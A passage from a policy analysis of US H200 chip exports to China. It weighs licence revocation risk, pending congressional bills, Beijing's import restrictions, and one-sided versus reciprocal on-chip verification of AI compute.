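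If there is also a 20 percent chance each year that the seller cuts everyone off for political reasons, an honest buyer's expected supply falls to 3.36 years. A cheating buyer faces both this risk and the risk of being caught, so it has a 64 percent chance of getting through each year and can expect 2.48 years. Cheating now shortens the expected supply by only 0.88 years. The political risk has cut the penalty for cheating by more than two-fifths, which gives the buyer less reason to comply.

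The seller's power to revoke deters cheating to the extent that revocation depends on what the buyer does. Even a seller that cares only about enforcement therefore gains something by becoming more predictable.

Washington still has a serious reason to want discretion to revoke. BIS might learn that AI models trained on H200s are more dangerous than it had thought, or a crisis over Taiwan might make any chip sale to China intolerable. Neither would be a violation by the buyer. If the US government had promised to revoke only for violations, it would have to keep selling or break its promise, and most governments would break it. A promise with explicit exceptions for such emergencies would be less generous, but the buyer would have more reason to believe it.

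### Yearly licences for Samsung and SK hynix

American policy toward Samsung and SK hynix shows what can happen to a buyer that nobody has accused of cheating. The two South Korean companies, the world's leading makers of computer memory, run large factories in China that depend on American chipmaking tools. When BIS restricted those tools in October 2022, it gave the companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it replaced this with an open-ended permission, called validated end-user status, which lets approved factories receive listed goods without individual licences.

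That permission lasted a little over two years. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw it at the end of December, calling it a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. In late December, Reuters reported that Washington had approved yearly licences for both companies to bring in tools during 2026.

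The two companies come from a treaty ally and had relied on earlier permissions when they invested heavily, so a Chinese company could hardly expect better treatment. But Washington gave them four months' notice and let their factories keep running under shorter-term permissions.

With an open-ended permission, the factories keep receiving tools unless American officials decide to stop the shipments, whereas with a yearly licence the shipments stop unless officials renew it. A delay or a quarrel over something else can then be enough to end supply, and Washington has something to bargain with every year. A missed renewal would hurt a factory much sooner than it would a data centre full of H200s, because a factory needs a steady stream of spare parts.

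### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to writing some of the controls into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give it a say over individual chip licences. Brian Mast introduced the House version in December 2025, as the administration was preparing to license the H200. The bill covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed licence for China and other rival states, and Congress would have 30 days to block it with a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says arms sales have gone through the same process since 1976.

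A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, so the 30 days would mostly bring delay and publicity, which could still discourage a Chinese company from placing a large order.

Early versions of the act would have been much riskier for buyers, because they would have cancelled licences that companies had obtained by following the rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, the House bill would have ended existing licences and refused new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy. The Senate version, which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored in April 2026, would also have ended existing licences, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*.

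In July 2026 the act moved toward inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would add three export-control measures to the Senate's version through a manager's amendment, a package of changes proposed by the senators in charge of a bill. The measures are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, which includes location checks, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The July text shortened a proposed ban on selling the most advanced chips to rival states from two years to 18 months.

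Banks's summary of that text, which WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reproduces, does not mention ending existing licences. For less advanced chips, such as the H200, it lists these requirements:

- The Commerce Department must certify to Congress that a sale will not reduce American supply, break the rules on users and uses, or let unauthorised parties use the chips remotely.
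- Every sale needs its own licence, so the department cannot approve exports to a whole country at once.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 already includes much of this. Putting the conditions in a statute would stop a later administration from dropping them with a new rule.

The measures gained their last important supporter on December 3, 2026, when Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the final defence package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the text within days. At a hearing with Jensen Huang the same day, Scott said the door on advanced chips to China "must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

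As of December 4 none of this was law. Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill, and President Trump had to sign it. Another Banks measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed at this stage in 2025, when Nvidia, with the White House's backing, lobbied successfully to remove it from the defence bill. That act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips.

If the package passes, for at least 18 months no administration could offer China Blackwell chips in exchange for verification. H200s would still be available, but each sale would require more steps. The MATCH Act would also require foreign companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened this from a complete ban. Faisal mentions no similar provision for AI chips, so buyers' access to H200 repairs would not change.

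These bills limit the president's freedom to sell, but nothing in the published summaries limits his freedom to stop selling, and BIS would keep its power to revoke a licence without notice. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government had condemned the three measures in July.

### What would make the offer more believable

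Longer licences would help less than their length suggests. BIS licences normally last four years, and Part 750 allows longer ones for multi-year projects, so a five-year supply agreement would need no new law. But BIS can revoke a licence on any day before it expires. If the risk of revocation were 20 percent a year, a buyer could expect a four-year licence to last 2.95 years. The main benefit of a longer licence is that sales continue unless somebody decides to stop them, a benefit Samsung and SK hynix lost.

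BIS could deal with the problem more directly by announcing that it will revoke H200 licences only for listed violations or a declared emergency. It could copy the procedure it already uses for refusals, with written reasons, time to reply and a right of appeal, and suspend shipments while it considered the case so that a guilty buyer gained nothing from the delay. The chips already delivered would keep running with or without a hearing, so the seller would lose very little by following a fair procedure. But this would still be only a rule, and BIS could amend it as it did in 2011.

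Delivering the chips in stages protects both sides because neither has to trust the other with very much at once. If 100,000 chips are delivered in five equal batches, a buyer who stops reporting after the first batch forfeits 80,000 chips, and a seller who breaks the deal at that point leaves the buyer 80,000 short. This protection shrinks with each delivery, since the seller can withhold only 20,000 chips after the fourth batch and none after the fifth. A rolling agreement with no final batch would avoid this because the buyer would always be waiting for another delivery, most plausibly of newer chips. It would work only as long as the buyer wanted American chips, and Huawei's progress makes that less certain each year.

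Staging also suits some buyers badly, for the reason given above about training clusters. The later agreement between the United States and India, in 2008, addressed a similar fear. Either side had to give a year's written notice to end it, and Washington promised to support an Indian fuel reserve to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of the reactors. The equivalent for chips would be to let the buyer stockpile spares. That would reassure the buyer but weaken the seller's threat to stop sales, and spare accelerators in a warehouse are much easier to misuse than fuel under inspection.

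A neutral body could judge whether the buyer had broken the terms, but Washington is unlikely to accept binding judgments about its export controls. When China complained to the World Trade Organization about the chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the organisation to decide. It would be easier to agree on a body that only established facts, such as whether a group of chips had left its declared site, and left the response to Washington. If the body found no violation, Washington could still revoke the licences, but it would have to admit that it had other reasons, and other buyers would notice. Beijing would also have to agree, because the body would need access to sites in China.

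Congress could give the strongest domestic guarantee by passing a law that allowed BIS to revoke these licences only on stated grounds. A president could not override such a law with a letter to Nvidia, which is how BIS imposed the licence requirement for the H20. But Congress could later repeal the law, and a statute can end a supply arrangement as well as protect one, as India learned from the 1978 act. There is also no sign of the votes needed to pass such a law. Warren, who backs all three of the bills now going into the defence package, summed up their purpose as "Don't send chips to China". For the near future, an administration that wants to make a credible offer would have to rely on what it can do alone, chiefly staging deliveries and publishing grounds for revocation. The buyer would have to accept that the next administration could undo both.

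## Why China might accept or refuse

China might refuse even an offer that buyers could rely on. A sale needs a Chinese company that wants the chips and a Chinese government willing to let them in. From mid-2025, the companies mostly wanted American chips but the government mostly kept them out, although none of the chips on offer came with compulsory on-chip verification.

### The backdoor dispute

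China raised the subject of on-chip verification before the United States had asked China to accept it. In July 2025, soon after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again, the Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might hide "backdoors" in chips and devices. A manufacturer could use a backdoor to switch on a microphone or send data back to itself. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

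Ten days later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and hand over supporting documents, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC's reasons were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

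The first ground was accurate. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that spring, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". But neither imposed any requirement on the H20, which Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell in China. The second ground concerned features Nvidia could build, and the CAC cited no test showing that the H20 had them.

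Nvidia denied the charge the same evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could access or control them remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was also a message to American lawmakers, argued that a built-in off-switch would help hackers, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia said it had no objection to software that monitors chips "with the user's knowledge and consent".

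No public evidence contradicts Nvidia's denial about the H20, but a Chinese regulator could not confirm it without examining the chip's design. Nvidia has also since blurred the distinction it drew between hidden controls and optional software. Foreign neoclouds in its programme know that Fleet Intelligence locates their chips, but they must now allow this if they want to stay. A Chinese official who distrusts American chips can therefore point to an announced feature instead of alleging a secret one. However, nobody has shown that Nvidia's data-centre chips can be shut down remotely.

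The summons itself posed little threat to Nvidia, since Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000. The larger danger was that it might lead to a formal cybersecurity review, like the one the CAC opened into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023. Micron failed that review within two months. Operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them. The CAC did not announce such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, but Chinese buyers knew what had happened to Micron's customers.

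### How Beijing kept the H20 out

On August 10, 2025, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV told readers that Nvidia's H20 chip was not advanced, green, or safe, and that they could choose not to buy it, as Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) reported. Two days later, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the chip. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

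The arguments that helped the US administration defend H20 sales at home also gave Beijing reasons to refuse the chip. Geopolitechs writes that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick publicly played down its quality and said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that it had asked Washington to lift the ban.

The pressure became an order in September. Days after Chinese regulators found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law, the CAC told leading technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, as Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*. Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to stay within American limits. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, but they had to cancel existing orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop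 Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* describes a broader instruction covering all Nvidia products. By then, senior officials had concluded that Chinese chips performed about as well as the ones Nvidia designed for China, a different reason from the security risk the CAC had raised in July.

Customs officers then enforced the guidance. Until that autumn, they had done little to stop chips as long as the importer paid the duties. In the weeks before October 10, teams at major ports began checking shipments for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. One person told the Financial Times that the checks later extended to all advanced chips, partly to catch chips smuggled in violation of American rules. Some officers also checked past imports for false declarations.

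Chinese customs was therefore performing some of the functions that BIS wants on-chip verification to perform. Beijing was protecting its chipmakers, while Washington was trying to hold back those chipmakers and their customers, but both governments had an interest in knowing which Nvidia chips were entering China.

### From a ban to a ration on the H200

Beijing at first treated the much better H200 almost the same way. Nusca (2026) reported the first requests to stop buying on January 8, 2026, in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*. The following week, as BIS published its new licensing rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. Customs authorities told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country. One source in Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted,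 sources say* called this "basically a ban for now".

The officials gave no reasons. Reuters' sources could not tell whether Beijing wanted a permanent ban to help Chinese chipmakers, was undecided, or was looking for something to bargain with. In February the Institute for Security and Technology described reports that officials were approving some imports if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. If this meant seven Chinese chips for every three foreign ones, a company importing 30,000 H200s would have to buy 70,000 Chinese chips.

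The government relaxed the ban in July. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed, why they needed them, and why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total under discussion was below 200,000, which Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, put at less than half of what companies had requested.

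The August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came to about 10,000 chips each. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory but, according to Tom's Hardware, cannot supply enough electricity to run them.

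Beijing set this limit, and American export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a location check that caught these chips crossing into Shenzhen would mainly help enforce Chinese industrial policy.

McGuire saw China's refusal of the H20 as a way to get better chips, while Rhodium Group thought Beijing's push for self-reliance was sincere. Trump approved the H200 within four months of China's H20 ban, as one would expect if McGuire were right. But Beijing then blocked the H200 too, and later let in only a small share of what its companies wanted. It might have been holding out for Blackwell. Rhodium's account needs fewer assumptions, though it must also allow that a severe shortage can lead Beijing to let some chips in.

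### What the companies wanted

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. At around $27,000 each, the orders would have cost about $54 billion. Customers often order too much when a product is scarce, so real demand was probably lower, but it was still far above the 200,000 that Beijing was considering in July.

Chinese AI companies compare chips mainly on price and performance. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 100,000 H200s would in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI was reported to have. With 280,000, DeepSeek would have matched the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2 in March 2026. A lab competing with others at home and abroad has strong reasons to want that much computing power, and it gains little if Huawei becomes a better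 supplier in 2030.

The government also has to consider the chip industry, the security of its own networks and its bargaining position with Washington. It loses much less than ByteDance does when a ByteDance model launches six months late. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found Chinese commentators arguing over the same choice after Trump approved H200 sales to China.

A chips-for-verification trade could further divide Chinese companies from their government. A company buying the chips would worry mainly that the checks could expose its commercial secrets. The government would worry more about what an American agency could learn from thousands of chips at once, and whether the agency could turn them off. A company might therefore accept terms that its government would forbid.

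### Reasons to refuse

The July 2025 summons shows that the Chinese authorities regard foreign tracking as a security risk in itself. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, explains the objection more fully, using the worldwide licensing rule that BIS drafted and then withdrew in March 2026. The rule would have required buyers of medium-sized clusters to disclose their data centre's purpose, their customers and even the design of their models, which Yao and Li call largely "one-way transparency". Companies would probably have got no chips if they refused, but might have lost their customers' trust if they agreed.

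Yao and Li also expected BIS to claim the right to inspect foreign data centres and read their operating logs. Washington would then be treating computers on another country's soil as an American "enclave". The two were thinking of Europe and Southeast Asia, but the objection is stronger for China, which would be exposing its data centres to its main rival.

On-chip verification also carries a legal risk that a company could easily overlook. General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules forbids anyone who knows of a violation involving a controlled item from taking part in further dealings with it. If a chip left its approved location, its owner could face penalties, and so could firms that serviced it knowing of the violation. A buyer would therefore want to know whether a check missed because of a failed cable counts as a violation. If it does, an innocent buyer could lose access to repairs.

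China's most important reason to refuse is probably to protect its domestic chipmakers. H200 imports take few sales from Huawei while it is short of chips, but Chinese officials are planning for the years when it can make more. The Straits Times reports that Beijing held up H200 imports partly because it feared that a flood of American processors would hinder its long-standing goal of building a domestic chip industry.

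A cap on sales does not remove the worry that buying American chips would keep China behind. Yao and Li argue that by limiting the number and performance of the chips it sells, Washington could keep foreign competitors "in a long-term follower position" with fewer drawbacks than cutting them off, which might speed up their own chipmaking. John Moolenaar's proposal to sell China chips slightly better than its own would do this deliberately. A Chinese official could therefore accept that each sale helped the buyer and still oppose the arrangement.

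Accepting the checks would also set a precedent. If Beijing let an American server check chips in Shanghai, Washington could ask for similar checks on chipmaking machines or add metering to the next generation of accelerators. Other governments that sell China technology could ask for checks too. After the sudden halts in H20 and H200 supply, Beijing has good reason to doubt that access would last long enough to justify the concession.

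The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that tighter monitoring raises a country's counterintelligence concerns and gives it another reason to build its own computing power. Washington's conditions can therefore shorten China's dependence on American chips, which is what allows Washington to impose them.

### Reasons to accept

Chinese chips cannot yet do everything Chinese labs need. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who saw the July decision as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, said that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Beijing's choice of buyers fits this explanation. The government let a few important foundation model developers buy the H200 and otherwise limited imports, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance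 goals with AI growth* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

China blocked the H200 in January but began allowing imports in July, after demand for computing power had grown. Nothing in the public record suggests that the chip became more secure in between. The same demand could make officials tolerate some verification, at least for chips that Huawei cannot replace.

Legal purchases would also benefit companies that now use smuggled or rented chips. Nvidia does not repair smuggled chips, Chinese customs has begun looking for them, and the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres threatens the supply of rented ones. A buyer whose chips passed a daily location check could show both governments that it held them lawfully. This benefit depends on the seller publishing clear rules about what counts as a violation and how a buyer can dispute one.

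Beijing could also gain some say over the checks. In 2025 the CAC objected to features that Americans were designing without Chinese involvement. As a party to an agreement, China could insist on inspecting the code, limiting what the chip reports or putting the checking server under joint control. It could also demand checks on American chips in return. If China stays out, Congress and Nvidia will decide the design without it, and the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia will still have those features.

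The Chinese government has not publicly ruled out such a deal. When reporters asked about the H200 in July 2026, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade. Beijing could use this language to refuse American conditions, but it would not prevent Beijing from signing an agreement it could present as mutual.

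### An illustrative decision

An example with invented numbers shows how these reasons combine. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter. Suppose a supply of American chips with no conditions and no risk of interruption is worth 100 to a Chinese company, and the Chinese chips it could buy instead are worth 45. Verification reduces the value of the American chips by 25, because it exposes the company's secrets, requires engineering work and creates a risk of false accusation.

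The company also has to guess how much of the promised access it will actually get. With a 20 percent chance each year that the seller ends the arrangement, the expected share over five years is 67 percent. The offer is then worth

0.67 × 100 − 25 = 42

which is less than 45, so the company refuses. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, the expected share is 90 percent, and the offer is worth

0.90 × 100 − 25 = 65

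so the company accepts. The break-even share is 70 percent, because 70 − 25 = 45. The first offer misses by so little that lowering the yearly risk from 20 to 17 percent would rescue it.

The calculation assumes that the buyer bears the full cost of verification even if access ends early. That is reasonable for secrets, which the buyer cannot take back once revealed. But if the checks and their costs ended when the seller stopped supplying, the first offer would be worth 0.67 × (100 − 25) = 50, and the company would accept. A seller could therefore improve its offer at little loss to itself by promising that the buyer can stop reporting if it loses access.

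The terms of the deal affect all four numbers, though the seller has little control over the second.

| Number | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips (100) | A newer generation; guaranteed repairs and software | A low cap on quantity; Beijing's rule keeping chips in Hong Kong |
| Value of Chinese chips (45) | More output from Huawei; better software for its chips | Controls on chipmaking tools and on imported memory |
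| Cost of verification (25) | Metering; an operating licence; reports sent to an American agency | Location checks only; code the buyer can inspect; a neutral body running the server |
| Share of access kept (67 or 90 percent) | Published grounds for revocation; deliveries in stages | An off-switch; new restrictions from Congress |

An operating licence makes the offer worse for China because it raises the cost of verification and lets the seller cut off chips it has already delivered. If the licence raised the cost to 40 and the expected share stayed at 67 percent, the offer would be worth only 27.

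### What refusing unverified chips implies

In the example, a company offered H200s with no on-chip conditions would buy them even at the lower level of trust, because they would be worth 67 to it and Chinese chips only 45. This matches the two million orders. The government refused, however. If it was weighing the same things, refusing must have been worth more than 67 to it. Suppose refusing was worth 70, with 45 from the Chinese chips and 25 from guaranteeing customers to Huawei and its competitors.

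| Offer | Worth | Company (alternative worth 45) | Government (alternative worth 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification, 67 percent of access | 67 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Full verification, 67 percent | 42 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Full verification, 90 percent | 65 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Location checks costing 10, 90 percent | 80 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Better chip worth 150, full verification, 67 percent | 76 | Accepts | Accepts |

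The more reliable offer was good enough for the company but is not good enough for the government, which would need an expected share of 95 percent to accept full verification. A buyer that refuses chips without on-chip features will accept the same chips with them only if the seller improves something else. Washington would have to offer a better chip, lighter checks or a more reliable supply, and probably more than one of these.

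The government's figure of 70 could be too high. If Beijing blocked the H200 only to gain something in negotiations, its alternative was really worth less than that, and a modest improvement might be enough for it to accept. The figure could also be too low, since nobody can switch off an H200 already in a Chinese data centre, and buyers could expect to keep more than 67 percent of what they had planned. The case for refusal is clearer with the H20, because officials thought Chinese chips were about as good. If the H20 was worth 50 and Chinese chips 45, and verification reduced the H20's value by 25, China would refuse the offer even if access were certain.

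The government's later behaviour shows that it can accept some chips and refuse others. The first few thousand H200s do work that Chinese chips do badly, such as training a leading model, and take almost no business from Huawei. For that work, the Chinese alternative might be worth only 20, compared with 42 for even the fully verified offer at 67 percent. Later chips would increasingly do work that Huawei's could do almost as well. Beijing could therefore accept a small number of verified chips for a few labs while refusing to let them become the normal choice for Chinese data centres. That might be acceptable to a seller worried about China's total computing power, though the deal would be much smaller than Nvidia wants.

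For some users, the benefits probably cannot outweigh the drawbacks of verification, contrary to what the example assumes. The August 2025 notices were strictest about government and national security work, and it is hard to imagine a chip good enough to persuade Beijing to let an American server contact a military data centre. The checked chips would then go to companies such as ByteDance, and the military would keep to Chinese or smuggled ones. Washington would welcome the companies' use of checked chips, but it would learn nothing about the users it fears most.

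The table shows two changes that would win over the Chinese government. One is a better chip, which the pending defence package would rule out. The other is lighter checks and a steadier supply of the H200, a chip that American data centres are already retiring.

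## One-sided and reciprocal verification

The trades described so far are one-sided, because BIS or Nvidia would learn about the buyer's chips while the buyer would learn nothing about American ones. Washington could also make on-chip checks easier for Beijing to accept by agreeing to reciprocal verification, in which the seller opens its own AI chips to the same kind of checks.

### From one-sided to mutual checks

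There are several steps between these two arrangements, and each gives the buyer more than the one before.

| Arrangement | What the buyer learns | What the seller gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips only | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same checks, with results shared | What the seller knows about the buyer's chips | The ability to accuse the buyer on secret evidence |
| Design review by both sides | How the feature works | Some of the chipmaker's trade secrets |
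| Declarations of the seller's data centres | Where American AI chips are, and how many | Secrecy about the size of its clusters |
| Full mutual verification | What American AI chips are doing | Secrecy about large training runs, and the freedom to exceed agreed limits |

Washington would lose very little by sharing the results. Each chip would send the same signed report to BIS and to the buyer. If BIS claimed that 500 chips had left their declared site, the buyer could check the claim against its own copies of the reports.

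A design review would let Chinese engineers study the feature before anyone installed it, which might have settled the 2025 dispute over backdoors in the H20. However, Aarne and Petrie note that a chipmaker may have built its security functions tightly into its other proprietary systems. Nvidia might then be unable to show Chinese engineers the security functions without also revealing those systems.

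With declarations, the seller starts to report on itself. Washington might list every American data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips, along with its owner. Outsiders can already find much of this information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the sites holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A list of the largest commercial sites would therefore give Beijing little information that its own analysts could not work out. Small and government sites are harder to find, so declaring them would reveal more.

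Under full mutual verification, each side could check how the other side uses its AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training until developers can build superintelligence safely. In the inspection regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, every AI chip would sit in a monitored building and inspectors would at first have constant physical access. Foreign or international inspectors would therefore be inside the US data centres of companies such as Google.

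### Trusting a chip from the other side

Even a one-sided check needs some trust from the buyer. A Chinese official would be relying on a feature that an American company designed and TSMC built in Taiwan. The design could contain a hidden weakness, or the manufactured chip could differ from the design.

The two sides also have different opportunities to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a state with a specialised laboratory can take apart or alter individual chips, but that doing this to thousands of them is implausibly expensive. A backdoor inserted at the design stage or in the factory reaches a whole production run. China would own the chips, so it could tamper with individual ones, while the United States would have the opportunity to insert a backdoor. A verification feature that satisfies the United States could therefore still worry China.

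Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to get a design that rivals can trust. One is an international review of an existing design, in which the designers have to justify each choice. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial products would pass, since chipmakers rush to release them and buyers can rarely judge their security. Open projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes the design of a security chip for anyone to examine, would be a better starting point. But a suspicious state might still refuse to accept the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a flaw in a chip's physical defences would be even harder to spot.

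The rivals could instead design the feature together from the start, which would make it hard for either to slip in a design choice it could not explain.

If the two countries cannot cooperate that closely, each could supply its own security processor. The two processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. China would then need to trust only its own processor, and the extra hardware might raise the cost of the security features from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. But a faulty or sabotaged American processor could still lock the device. For a trade that requires only verification, it would be safer for the device to report the disagreement and keep running.

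The secret key a chip uses to sign its reports raises a similar problem, because anyone with a copy could forge evidence that the chip had left its site. The Chinese side could add a second key on delivery, and a report would count only if it was signed with both keys.

Sharing control of an operating licence is harder. Washington can still stop the chip alone if both governments must approve it, and Beijing can always approve its own chips if either approval is enough. The two would need a third key-holder, so that any two of the three could renew the licence. Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen when a key-holder fails to respond.

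### Inspecting the factory and sampling the chips

Once both sides trust the design, they have to check that the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie propose putting cameras and a representative of each bloc in every facility that makes the security processors. A separate body would test the processors, and each customer would receive a random selection of devices so that nobody could send a compromised batch to a particular buyer.

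Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in every 1,000, partly by imaging the chip in detail. If someone has altered *n* devices and inspectors sample a share *p* of the total, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.001, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one altered device if there are 1,000, a 95 percent chance if there are 3,000, and a chance under 10 percent if there are 100. For a shipment of 100,000 H200s, inspectors would examine 100 chips. Even destroying them all would cost only $3 million at $30,000 each, or 0.1 percent of the shipment's value.

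Inspecting a sample of chips works well against a backdoor in every chip if inspectors can recognise it. They may not be able to yet, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its published design as an unsolved problem.

The factory's location adds a political obstacle, because Taiwan's government would have to let officials from mainland China, which claims the island, into TSMC's plants. Giving each bloc its own security processor would reduce this problem, since China could make its processor at home.

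### Equipment outside the chip

A buyer that distrusts the chip could agree to monitoring by separate devices. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy data sent between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Both sides would examine these devices before installation.

A small cluster that both sides trusted would rerun a random sample of the operator's declared work and compare the results with the recorded traffic. The power readings would show roughly how much computing took place in total. If the declared work accounted for only 70 percent of that total, the operator would have to explain the rest.

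Unlike a feature built by Nvidia, a tap might also work on Huawei's chips. The US and China could then put the same equipment on Ascend chips in Shenzhen and Blackwell chips in Tennessee, although Koopmanschap and Barten say it is still unclear whether such methods can cover every chip without built-in security.

Engineers have begun to test the idea. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning work on a rack of H200s, the chip at the centre of the current trade. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring of H100 servers and publishes its results, including failures.

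The cluster that reruns the work may be the hardest part, because it would handle both sides' code and perhaps their models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order".

### How soon the methods could be ready

The studies broadly agree that rivals could verify each other's large-scale AI work but that most of the technology is years away. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to evade the on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. They think interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation.

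Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research. They are most optimistic about one version of the flexHEG, the second processor that Aarne and Petrie describe. Engineers could probably design and test this version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and built special hardware.

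Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Inspectors could visit data centres now, and software location checks need only engineering work. Metering, and attestation that can withstand a hostile state, still need research. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites another four years for the new chips to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

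The methods that will be ready soonest therefore require the most access to people and buildings. A government that wanted reciprocity in 2027 would have to offer visits rather than rely on chips to verify its compliance.

### Can one-sided checks last?

The case for one-sided checks is that the buyer receives chips in return and can count the deliveries itself. Similarly, a bank inspects a borrower's accounts, but the borrower can see whether the money has arrived without inspecting the bank's. Baker and colleagues argue that if exporters could verify how customers use their chips, governments might replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and companies could earn more without harming national security. This argument doesn't require the United States to let others verify how it uses its own chips.

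Critics of one-sided checks reply that the buyer learns nothing about the seller's conduct. If China agreed not to train military models on its H200s, it would have no evidence that the Pentagon was holding back too. Baker and colleagues expect states to refuse limits on their own AI work if they cannot trust others to accept the same limits, since holding back alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

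Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow its AI development on terms that keep it permanently in second place. Salib still expects that Washington will need to apply pressure, and proposes threatening trade restrictions to bring Beijing to a mutual deal.

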